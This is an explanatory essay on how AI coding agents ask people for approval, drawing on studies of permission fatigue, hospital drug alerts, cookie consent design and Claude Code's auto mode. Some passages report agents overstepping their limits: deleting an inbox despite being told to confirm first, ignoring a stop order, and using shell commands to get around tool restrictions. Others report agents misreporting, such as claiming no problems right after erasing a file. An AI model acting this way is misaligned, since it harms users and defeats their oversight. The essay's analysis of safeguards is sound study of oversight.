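Researchers can tell whether people are attentive only if they know which requests are harmful. When Anthropic planted a dangerous command among the prompts shown to 1,053 paid testers, the share who caught it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is a much better sign of declining attention than a 97% approval rate, although any of the three explanations could account for the drop.

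### What repeated approval says about preferences

Developers describe all three. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, combines interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through all the requests, which sounds like overload. The same person worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. That could be habituation, or a sensible conclusion that the requests were harmless. Another interviewee approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

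In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.) A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the real share is higher, because people may not notice or admit that their attention has slipped. Respondents rated themselves higher on another question, where 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions.

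But many respondents tried to save their attention for the most important requests. About three quarters checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. The survey can't show whether they succeeded, since a developer who skims has to notice that a request is unusual before deciding to read it properly.

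The researchers conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or time pressure, and that vendors should not treat it as a settled preference. This matters for products that learn from past decisions when to stop asking. Suppose a developer allows 40 database commands in a row during a hurried afternoon. If the product then stopped asking, the developer's lapse would have a lasting effect, and it would be hard to correct because the developer would no longer see the requests.

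The study relies on self-reports from people recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, so it can't establish how often people approve requests carelessly. But even some careless approvals are a problem for a product that learns from approvals, because the record of clicks looks the same whether or not the user was paying attention. A safer design would ask the user directly whether to allow such commands in future, preferably when no task depends on the answer.

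Asking less often can also help users catch more harmful actions, depending on how attentive they were before. Suppose a product removes 90% of its prompts, and one in five harmful actions no longer triggers one. A user who used to catch 10% of harmful actions would do as well by catching 12.5% of those that still trigger a prompt, which seems achievable with one tenth as many interruptions. A careful user who used to catch 90% would do worse even with perfect attention, because only 80% of harmful actions now trigger a prompt. Tiered alerts, which interrupt people only for the most serious risks, involve the same trade-off.

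## How a request for review is presented

A product's designers choose how it asks the user for review, as well as whether it asks. A request to change the shop's database could halt the agent until the developer answers, or appear as a line in a log while the work continues. It could look like every other request or stand out. It could show the command or describe what will happen to the customers' records. The developer might be able to allow it with one keystroke or have to type a reason first.

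Hospitals have tried most of these options on doctors, and some of their most striking results are easy to misread.

### Blocking, interrupting and informing

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic hospitals whose prescribing software used the same service to detect dangerous drug combinations. Only one hospital tiered its alerts, meaning that it displayed them differently according to severity. The two systems produced 71,350 alerts in a year. Prescribers accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other.

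The hospital with tiers used a hard stop for its most severe alerts. The software blocked the order whatever the doctor thought of the warning, so the 100% acceptance rate doesn't mean that tiering persuaded every doctor. A conference slide on the comparison, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, labels the two figures "hard stop" and "not a hard stop".

The moderately severe alerts are a fairer test of whether alerts persuaded prescribers, because prescribers at both hospitals could override them. Prescribers accepted 29% of these alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the hospital without. According to the slide, prescribers at the hospital with tiers may have had less alert fatigue because fewer of its alerts interrupted them. That is plausible, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and tiering also changed how the alerts looked.

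A much larger study shows the same pattern across three levels of force. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, examined a year of prescriptions at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The software flagged 123,914 of them:

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Stopped |
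|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or record a reason for keeping it | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The last figure again mostly reflects a block. But a doctor could get past a warning by writing a reason, and more than half of the prescriptions still stopped there. Once a doctor had recorded a reason, the prescription went ahead 97% of the time.

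Different kinds of mistake may explain some of the gap between levels. Doctors withdrew 68% of the prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, but under 2% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. A wrong dose is easy to fix, while a doctor who picks an unusual drug has often done so on purpose. If most reminders were about the choice of drug, few doctors would have changed their minds at any level. The dose of one nasal spray accounted for 37% of all the prescriptions stopped.

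A message can also work without interrupting. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, studied a hospital in Seoul where warnings appear under the prescription as the doctor types it, in red, orange or blue by severity. The doctor can ignore them and carry on. Over 18 months, doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts, so they changed the order in the other 38%, compared with 1% for the reminders in Shanghai.

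The timing probably helped, because changing a half-written order takes a few keystrokes. More than half of the alerts concerned doses. The 38% may also include corrections that doctors would have made anyway before finishing the order. The effect weakened after about a year, when overrides began to rise, and the average doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

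The equivalent of the Seoul design for an agent would be a note beside the plan or diff that the developer is already reading. This suits comments about a clumsy function or an unusual file name. It would work poorly as a warning that the agent is about to delete the customer table, because the agent would finish the deletion before anyone saw the note.

A hard stop is the safest choice for such a command if the rule behind it is right, but people have to obey it even when the rule is wrong. In the Belgian hospital studied by Van De Sijpe and colleagues, a hard stop would have blocked thousands of prescriptions from doctors who were only switching patients from one blood thinner to another.

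One compromise is to block an action but let the user get around the block by taking a deliberate step. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions, and Anthropic has designed it never to approve certain ones, such as sending secrets to an outside server. A user who still wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Products can also limit how long a request waits. In Shanghai, if a pharmacist was online, the software sent them any warning that a doctor wanted to override, and it issued the prescription if they didn't respond within 30 seconds. This happened in 295 of the 1,384 cases that reached a pharmacist. An agent that treated silence as approval would spend less time idle, but it would proceed without review whenever the developer was away.

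### Showing which requests are serious

Most permission prompts look alike, and a familiar appearance itself reduces attention. Hospital pharmacists report a similar problem with drug safety alerts. In a survey of 106 of them (Alshehri and Alanazi, 2023, *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*), 71% said the alerts for highly critical drug combinations were similar to those for minor ones, and 94% wanted more information about the level of risk. About half found the pop-ups hard to understand.

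A severity label is useful only if it separates some requests from others. Every alert in the Belgian study had the highest severity level, and doctors still overrode most of them. If an agent product showed every database command in red, developers would soon learn that red indicated a database command, whether or not it was risky.

Deciding which commands deserve the red label is harder. Agent products sort commands by matching their text against patterns. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found about 150 such rules built into Claude Code, 122 in Copilot for VS Code, 10 in OpenCode and none in Cursor. But a command's text does not reliably show what the command will do. A rule that catches the standard command for deleting a file misses a line of Python that deletes the same file. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of agents misusing files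 and found this kind of failure in 52 of them.

If a product colored its prompts by the same rules, it would sometimes show a destructive command in a reassuring blue. That could be worse than using no colors, because a developer who trusts the colors will read the blue prompts less carefully.

### Commands and their consequences

The 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come from bug trackers, social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. They consist of 158 incidents in which an agent did real harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were permanent.

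Zhong and colleagues traced 105 of the reports partly to the way users reviewed actions. In 80, the user had turned on auto-approve. In 31, the product asked for approval, but the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do. (Six reports involved both.)

These numbers cannot show how dangerous either practice is, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. Auto-approve played a part in 28% of the reports, and Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. If other products are similar, auto-approve may appear often in the reports largely because it is widely used. The two shares are only roughly comparable, since the reports cover 13 products and a longer period.

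The reports are better evidence of *how* a prompt can fail. Sometimes the command is too complicated. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched for both the old and the new word. The prompt also offered to stop asking about the editing command in future, although the same command can alter any file the agent can reach.

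Sometimes the command in a prompt is too simple to reveal what it will do. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains. A command to build a program may run code from an outside package, and that code may copy the user's login keys. The user can't catch this by reading the prompt more carefully, because it doesn't include the code.

Small details can also change what a command does. One agent tried to delete a file named ~ (a tilde). On many systems, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that instead. Someone who knew the agent's goal might well have approved the command.

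Compare two prompts for the same action in the payment-page task:

| Raw command | Statement of consequences |
|---|---|
| Run "python3 cleanup.py --env prod"? | Delete 1,204 customer records from the live shop? The last backup is nine hours old. You asked for a fix to the payment page. |

The developer would have to open the script to judge the first request. The second takes perhaps five seconds, and anyone who knows the shop can answer it. In the break-even condition, the second request lowers the review cost and raises the chance of catching a mistake. It also makes clear whether the action is reversible and distinguishes what the agent is allowed to do from what the user meant it to do, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends.

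But the agent is an unreliable author for the second prompt. In 68% of the reports where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. One agent said there had been no problems just after it erased a file. An agent that misunderstands its own command will describe what it wrongly thinks the command does, and a fluent description may convince the reviewer more than the raw text would.

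The description in a review request should come from observing what the command does. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. The agent can run ordinary commands without asking. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. YoloFS interrupts only when the agent tries to open something sensitive, such as a login key, with a prompt that names the file.

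In a test of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight after seeing the list of changes. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so they stayed in the list for the user to reject, and a user who accepts the final list without reading it gets no protection from them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed the user less. Like any file system, YoloFS cannot hold back an email or a card payment.

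*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests more cleanly how much the information matters, using an AI model as the reviewer. Each dangerous task had a safe twin in which the corresponding command did no harm. With a report of the command's observed effects, the reviewer blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Without the report, it was strict but inaccurate, blocking 61.8% of the safe twins. People might use such a report less well than a model, particularly late in the day, but they can do little better than guess when the prompt leaves out the facts that matter.

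Thinking in terms of consequences does not guarantee good decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions by approving each action, relying on a model to review it, or writing rules about acceptable consequences. The rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. However, people had to write them in advance and anticipate what the agent would do, whereas a prompt that describes one particular consequence is easier to judge. Still, people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions in the experiment, so human decisions made at the time did not reliably prevent overreach either.

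### Why users reject more plans than permission prompts

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Plans usually describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, which may help users judge them, but this may not explain the difference.

Because a plan contains many choices, the two rates would differ even if users were equally attentive to both. A plan for the payment page might specify which files to change, which library to use, whether to alter the database and which tests to write. The user rejects the whole plan if any of these is wrong. Suppose a user would object to 3% of individual decisions, and a plan contains 16 independent ones. The chance of at least one objection is

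1 − 0.97^16 = 0.39

A user who applied the same standards to both would then reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions. Real plans vary in length and their parts are not independent, so the close match is a coincidence. But the example shows how much of the gap bundling alone could produce.

Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not started. A user who asks for changes and then rejects the revised plan adds two rejections to the count for a single task. People who use plan mode may be the ones who want to discuss the work. Correcting a plan should lead to fewer objectionable actions later, so careful plan approval could itself lower the rejection rate for prompts.

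A useful experiment would present the same mistake, deleting the customer table, in two formats. Half of the participants would see it as a step in a plan, and the other half would see it in a permission prompt. The difference in how many people caught it would measure the effect of the format.

### How much effort approval should take

Designers who worry about careless approval sometimes make approval harder. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan had an unusually strict system. A doctor who wanted to prescribe a forbidden drug combination had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed every day, and then select a reason (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015, *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*).

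Over one year, doctors received 170 distinct alerts of this kind and overrode 111 (65.3%). Nobody overrides these alerts by reflex, so the study is good evidence that override rates can stay high even when overriding takes a great deal of effort. The doctors may often have been right, since their patients' records showed no harm from the combinations up to 28 months later. However, zero cases in 111 is compatible with a true harm rate of nearly 3%.

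The effort may have had some effect. Doctors in Hokkaido cancelled about a third of the orders, whereas doctors in the Belgian study accepted about an eighth of their alerts, even though overriding an alert required a password and a written reason. But the two hospitals warned about different drug combinations, and some doctors in Hokkaido may have cancelled because the pharmacist told them something useful. The records don't show what the pharmacists said.

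Requiring doctors to give a reason achieved very little. They could choose explanations such as an emergency or a planned change of dose, but nearly all chose "others". A developer who has to justify every command would probably start giving a similar catch-all answer within a day.

The phone calls were practical in Hokkaido because the alerts were rare, about one for every 1,600 prescriptions, not counting repeats. Frequency matters for AI agents too. Suppose a product makes the user spend 20 seconds answering a question before each approval. At $90 an hour, each question costs $0.50, so forty a day would take 13 minutes and cost $20.

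If one request in a thousand is harmful, and the question raises the share of harmful requests caught by 40 percentage points, asking is worthwhile only when a harmful action would cause a loss of more than $1,250. If the product asks only about a group in which one request in 50 is harmful, the threshold falls to $62.50, about the size of the restaurant deposit. The product must first identify that group, which is difficult if it has only the text of the command.

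The kind of effort a request demands from the reviewer also matters. A "cognitive forcing function" is a design that makes people think before they can proceed. In experiments published in 2021, well before today's agents, Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced overreliance on AI suggestions more than explanations did. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues recount in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) that people tended to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

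Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on AI plans. They gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks, such as one based on a set of product reviews. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both exercises was no improvement and may have been worse. But participants rated the exercise about changing a step as more helpful, so a vendor that chose between the two by asking its users would have picked the less effective one.

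The newer experiment therefore supports the older finding that forcing people to think can work, but complicates the finding that people dislike the designs that work. The best design was not especially burdensome, but participants misjudged which one helped them. However, these were writing tasks in a study, and nobody had to answer the same questions every day for a month. A question such as "What is this plan assuming about the database?" seems well suited to plan approval, which happens once per task. If it appeared with every permission prompt, people would start clicking through it.

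The alternative is to make checking easier. Explanations often fail to do this. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations left overreliance unchanged or increased it, because people took an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. The diner would need further research to check "I chose this restaurant because it has excellent reviews", but only a few seconds to compare "Friday, 7:30, four people, $60 deposit, no refund" with what they wanted.

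### What current products show

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen could stop during a task to ask for approval. The requests varied a lot in what they showed:

| What the user sees | Examples |
|---|---|
| A bare question, such as whether to allow the action | ChatGPT Actions, Manus |
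| The raw command | Claude Code's shell prompts |
| The command and an explanation of the risk | Gemini CLI, when the agent asks for wider permissions |
| A diff | Claude Code's file edits, Devin's finished changes |
| A plan | Devin |
| A summary that expands to show more detail | Copilot's agent mode, Cursor's administrator settings |

Wang and colleagues point out that the least frequent requests have the most informative formats. Users occasionally get a diff or a plan, but most of the prompts they answer contain a single line of code. A diff is also easy to produce because an edit specifies exactly what will change, whereas the product would have to work out what a shell command will change.

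The products also differ in when they ask for approval. According to Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot for VS Code ask before their built-in tools edit a file in the project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor allow the edit without asking. For files outside the project, Cursor allows access, Claude Code and OpenCode ask, and Gemini CLI and Copilot refuse. Codex asks before reading such a file and refuses to change it. A developer who switches to a product that asks less often may therefore see no request and wrongly assume that nothing unusual is happening.

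Most products let the user allow an action, deny it, or allow it and have the product remember the answer. A few offer more options. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user edit the action before approving it, and Devin accepts comments on a plan. Editing is useful when an action is nearly right, because the user doesn't have to reject it and wait for another attempt.

When a developer answers a request to delete records with a plain "deny", they may be objecting to that particular command or to deleting the records at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users specify which. Without that choice, an agent may look for another way to do the same thing. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, shell commands offered a way around limits on an agent's built-in tools. For example, an agent that could not read a file with one tool could print its contents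 with another.

The survey is partly out of date. Wang and colleagues found no product that used a model to check actions against the user's intentions, and argued that companies had learned to rely on people instead. Auto mode does make this check. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode, already the default on several Claude Code plans, would also become the default in most Claude apps. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared five commercial agents with 21 research proposals and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. *Let the Agent Do It?* summarizes their findings as showing that users of commercial agents often have to choose between tedious manual approval and opaque automated decisions.

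When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code first looks for a safer route and may ask the user if it can't find one. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to manual approval. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, the automated reviewer has denied something in only about 10% of sessions since mid-May. A request that follows a block is therefore rarer than an ordinary permission prompt and more likely to matter, so it would make sense for it to look different and explain why the action was blocked.

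Anthropic has also improved the information that the automated reviewer gets. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes runs, the model receives the current state of the project's files. Before code leaves the machine, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A developer reviewing these commands would want the same information.

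## Default settings and the design of consent choices

At the start of 2026, Claude Code's default settings required developers to approve most of what the agent did. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalog of agent products and their safety features, describes Claude Code as read-only by default, with edits and commands needing the user's approval. New installations now start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead and developers see few or no permission prompts. Developers who keep the default settings therefore do different amounts of review depending on when they installed Claude Code, without having decided how much to do.

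Either of them could switch modes with a keystroke or two, so the default would matter little if everyone knew what they wanted and acted on it.

### Why people keep a default

Most of the effort of changing a default goes into finding out what the alternatives do. Claude Code has six permission modes. If comparing them takes ten minutes, that costs a developer who earns $90 an hour $15 in time. A developer who answers 40 prompts a day, at five seconds each, spends $5 a day on them, so a better setting could recover that $15 in three days. Someone who uses an agent to book a restaurant table twice a month would need years to recover the time, and so has good reason to keep the default.

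Users may also take a default as advice. The vendor knows far more than a new user about how often its agent makes mistakes, so the user may assume the vendor picked a setting that suits most people. That assumption is sensible as long as the vendor wants the same things as the user.

Some people never notice that they have a choice. Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, surveyed visitors to a German-language shopping site about its cookie notice. Of the 49 respondents who had not clicked on the notice, 20 said they had not seen it. The true share may be higher, because very few visitors answered the survey and people who overlook a notice probably overlook survey invitations too.

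These forces probably keep permissive defaults in place longer than cautious ones. Every permission prompt reminds the user that a cautious default is on, and the prompt may offer a way to turn it off. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic, a prompt about a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A user who starts in auto mode sees a notice about it once, and after that only a label in the status bar. Pressing Shift+Tab would bring the prompts back, but nothing in an ordinary session gives the user a reason to press it. Too many prompts cause a small annoyance many times a day, while too few can lead to a rare loss that most users have never had.

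### Experiments with consent dialogs

The best evidence on how much a choice's design matters comes from dialogs that ask permission to collect data. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to consent when the dialog asked politely or when its button text made clear that the decision was voluntary. They were more likely to consent the more the dialog resembled a software license agreement, which people usually must accept before using a program.

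Böhme and Köpsell's explanation is that years of license agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one. They did not observe that training, but the explanation fits the later finding that habituation to one message carries over to others that look like it. It also suggests that some people would approve a permission prompt styled like an installation dialog without reading it.

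Most later experiments concern cookies, small files that let a website or its advertisers recognize a visitor's browser. European law requires websites to get consent for most cookies. Between November 2018 and March 2019, a shopping site showed new visitors different consent notices in rotation, and Utz and colleagues recorded how 82,890 visitors responded.

The first test changed only the notice's position. A notice in the bottom left corner got a response from 37.1% of visitors, compared with 9.6% for a bar along the bottom and 2.9% for a bar along the top. The corner notice was more likely to cover text that people wanted to read. Many visitors may have clicked just to get rid of it, since 44 of the 61 survey respondents who had clicked said the notice annoyed them.

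The second test changed the options, and one version listed several categories of cookies, each with a checkbox. Among visitors who either accepted or declined every category, 83.6% accepted when the boxes were already ticked and 0.16% accepted when the boxes were empty. Cookiebot, a company that supplies cookie notices, gave the researchers records of about three million decisions on 2,000 other websites, where 98.8% accepted with ticked boxes and 5.6% with empty ones.

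The shopping site decided who saw which version, so the two groups are very unlikely to have held such different opinions about cookies. Most visitors apparently cared too little to tick or untick a box. When the notice offered equally prominent buttons to accept or decline, many people accepted, so they had no strong objection to cookies but wouldn't make an extra effort to allow them.

Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested what happens when refusing takes more work than accepting. They examined 680 popular British websites with consent pop-ups and found that only 12.6% made rejecting all tracking as easy as accepting it. Then 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that showed a consent pop-up on every fourth page they visited. Each person answered 32 pop-ups in eight designs.

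Removing the "reject all" button from the first page of a consent pop-up raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. People could still refuse on a later page, but 93.1% of the time they stayed on the first. Afterwards, 25 of the 40 participants said their answers did not fully match what they wanted, and they most often blamed the design of the pop-ups. The participants were mostly young, university-educated people recruited largely through a computer science mailing list, so they should have coped better than the average web user.

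In the same experiment, people gave the same answers to pop-ups that blocked the page as to pop-ups that didn't, but they ignored the non-blocking ones almost four times as often. Blocking an agent until the user answers may likewise ensure an answer without making it more careful.

In a newer experiment, *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) showed American internet users six cookie banner designs during a week of ordinary browsing across thousands of websites. Their browser extension carried out people's choices wherever it could. When a neutral banner displayed all the options, 61% of people accepted all cookies.

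Hiding the option to reject behind an extra click reduced rejections by 9.4% in ordinary browsing and by 17.8% on websites that the researchers asked people to visit. Changing the order of the options raised acceptance by 3.8% at most, and graying out the alternatives raised it by less than 2%. Appearance had a larger effect in a study by Utz and colleagues, where 39.2% of visitors on phones accepted when the only option was a plain text link and 50.8% accepted when it was a highlighted button. But most visitors in the study left the site within ten seconds, so the button may have helped people notice the question without changing their minds.

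Farronato and colleagues also found that many people closed the banner without choosing, which was the second most common response in ordinary browsing, after accepting everything. Of the participants, 52.2% wrongly believed that closing the banner meant refusing, when on most American websites it means accepting. Designers of agent products must also decide what an unanswered or dismissed request means, and their users may be just as wrong about it.

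The experiment found no significant difference between people who saw a banner at most every ten minutes and people who saw one at most every hour. A week of cookie banners may be too short to cause the kind of fatigue that hospital alerts do. People spent an average of 7.3 seconds on the neutral banner, which would add up to about $4 worth of time per person per week if every website had a banner. The researchers estimate that a single choice for the whole browser would be worth $3.70 more per person per week than the best banner, mainly because it would save this time. The same time saving is the argument for standing rules in agent products.

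### Where agents differ from cookies

Farronato and colleagues conclude that the best cookie banner for consumers shows every option and treats closing the banner as acceptance, since most people would accept anyway. This is reasonable for cookies, because a wrong choice may lead to more tracking than someone wanted but rarely does them harm they would notice.

An agent's action can harm the person who allowed it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

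Most actions are much less serious. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. (A model made that judgment, and some of the actions may have been tests.) At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones.

Choosing a default by majority preference is unsafe when losses are rare but large. Suppose skipping prompts saves each user $5 a day, but each day one user in a thousand has a $10,000 loss that a prompt would have prevented. The average loss is then $10 per user per day, twice the saving, even though 999 users in a thousand would be happy with the setting on any given day.

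People also care more about an agent's settings than about a cookie notice. A visitor who will never return to a website has little reason to untick a box, while a developer who uses an agent all day has a strong reason to change a setting that keeps interrupting them. A default that would last for years on a cookie notice may therefore last less than a month in an agent product.

### How Claude Code users left a cautious default

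Anthropic published its study in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve, under which no action needs the user's permission, in roughly 20% of sessions. People who had reached about 750 sessions turned it on in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the moment the agent stops.

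Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. The 62% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because it counts developers who stopped prompts only for a harmless test command along with those who turned off every prompt.

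According to the current documentation, bypass mode doesn't appear among the modes a user can cycle through until the user enables it with a start-up command or in a settings file. One of the start-up commands contains the word "dangerously". If the same was true in June, a quarter of sessions started in a mode that Anthropic had made harder to reach than the others. Hiding an option behind one extra click changed many cookie choices, but the extra step to enable bypass mode evidently didn't deter these developers.

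Even so, a quarter of sessions doesn't necessarily mean a quarter of users, or that users made a new decision each time. Someone who enabled bypass mode in a settings file in March would still have been starting every session in it in June, and could have forgotten that setting as easily as one the vendor chose.

### Trust, better supervision or annoyance

Anthropic reads the February figures as a change of strategy. In its view, new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, by contrast, describes the rise in interruptions as slight and points out that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns.

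Part of the rise is bound to follow from the change of mode, because a user who can't deny a prompt has to interrupt instead. Treat the shares of sessions as shares of turns, and suppose that the chance of an interruption depends only on the mode. If m is the rate with prompts and a is the rate under auto-approve, then

0.8 × m + 0.2 × a = 5%

0.6 × m + 0.4 × a = 9%

which gives m = 1% and a = 21%. People would have to interrupt twenty-one times as often without prompts as with them, so the change of mode probably isn't the whole explanation. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges.

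Not every interruption is a form of supervision. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. If these shares are the same for experienced users, they correct the agent mid-task in about 3% of turns. Users also cannot interrupt in time to stop a command that deletes a customer table in under a second.

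Outside data are roughly consistent with Anthropic's on this point. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, finds that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they divided the coding with the agent. They objected more often after a turn ended, even in sessions where the agent wrote all the code. So people who let the agent run still check its output. But the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns in these sessions, far less often than in Anthropic's data, where it asked more often than users interrupted on complex tasks. Anthropic counts such questions as an important kind of oversight, and that argument is weaker if the agent seldom asks.

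There is some evidence that users' trust was justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users have good reason to watch an agent less closely when it needs less help, but how often it needs help is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters.

Auto-approve use may also rise with experience because the most experienced users differ from the rest, rather than because individuals changed their minds. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start, and people who disliked working with the agent may have left long before session 750.

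The rules that users write themselves look more like attempts to avoid annoyance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had almost equally broad rules, such as one allowing anything that starts with "python". (It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.) A developer who trusted the agent to run tests but not to delete files could have allowed only the test command. A rule for Python lets the agent run any program it has written, including one that deletes files.

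Some developers may not realize how much such a rule permits. But according to Anthropic, permission fatigue had been pushing Gusto's engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. That pressure has little to do with trust or careful targeting.

Each of the three explanations probably applies to some users. Better-targeted supervision has the weakest support, because neither study reports whether users interrupted dangerous actions or only slow ones. Annoyance has stronger support, and it implies that a strict default can protect a user less than a moderate one, because a developer who would have accepted five prompts a day may respond to fifty by turning them all off.

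### What people choose when they have to write the rules

In Yan's experiment, one group of participants had to decide in advance what an agent could do, with no answer preselected.

The study took place on August 4 and 5, 2026, with adults in the United States who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach. The overreaching actions included reading the user's private messages, deleting an old timesheet and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

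One group allowed or denied each action individually. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. People in the third group wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. The five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

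| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate for prompts about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). The gap with the second group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

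The rules themselves did little harm. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "allow" rules let through 15 cases of overreach and the "never" rules stopped 31. The other 199 cases led to permission prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. If they had denied these prompts as often as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the first group did.

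Yan's data can't show why the participants who wrote rules approved so much more. They may have felt that the rules were already protecting them, or taken a prompt as a sign that the action had passed some test. Prompt fatigue doesn't explain it, since they saw fewer prompts than the first group. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling didn't indicate how much they blocked.

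Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but 88% of the first group allowed it, and they may well have welcomed the help. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day began, participants had answered questions about similar actions. People in the rule-writing group later received 56 prompts about the kinds of action they had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

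Yan's software first assigned people to the three groups at random, but after the first 100 submissions it put every new participant in the rule-writing group, which was smaller than the others. These later participants could have differed from the earlier ones, but excluding them widens the gap between the rule-writing group and the first group to 25 points, so adding them did not create the result. Only 16 people in the rule-writing group were randomly assigned, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

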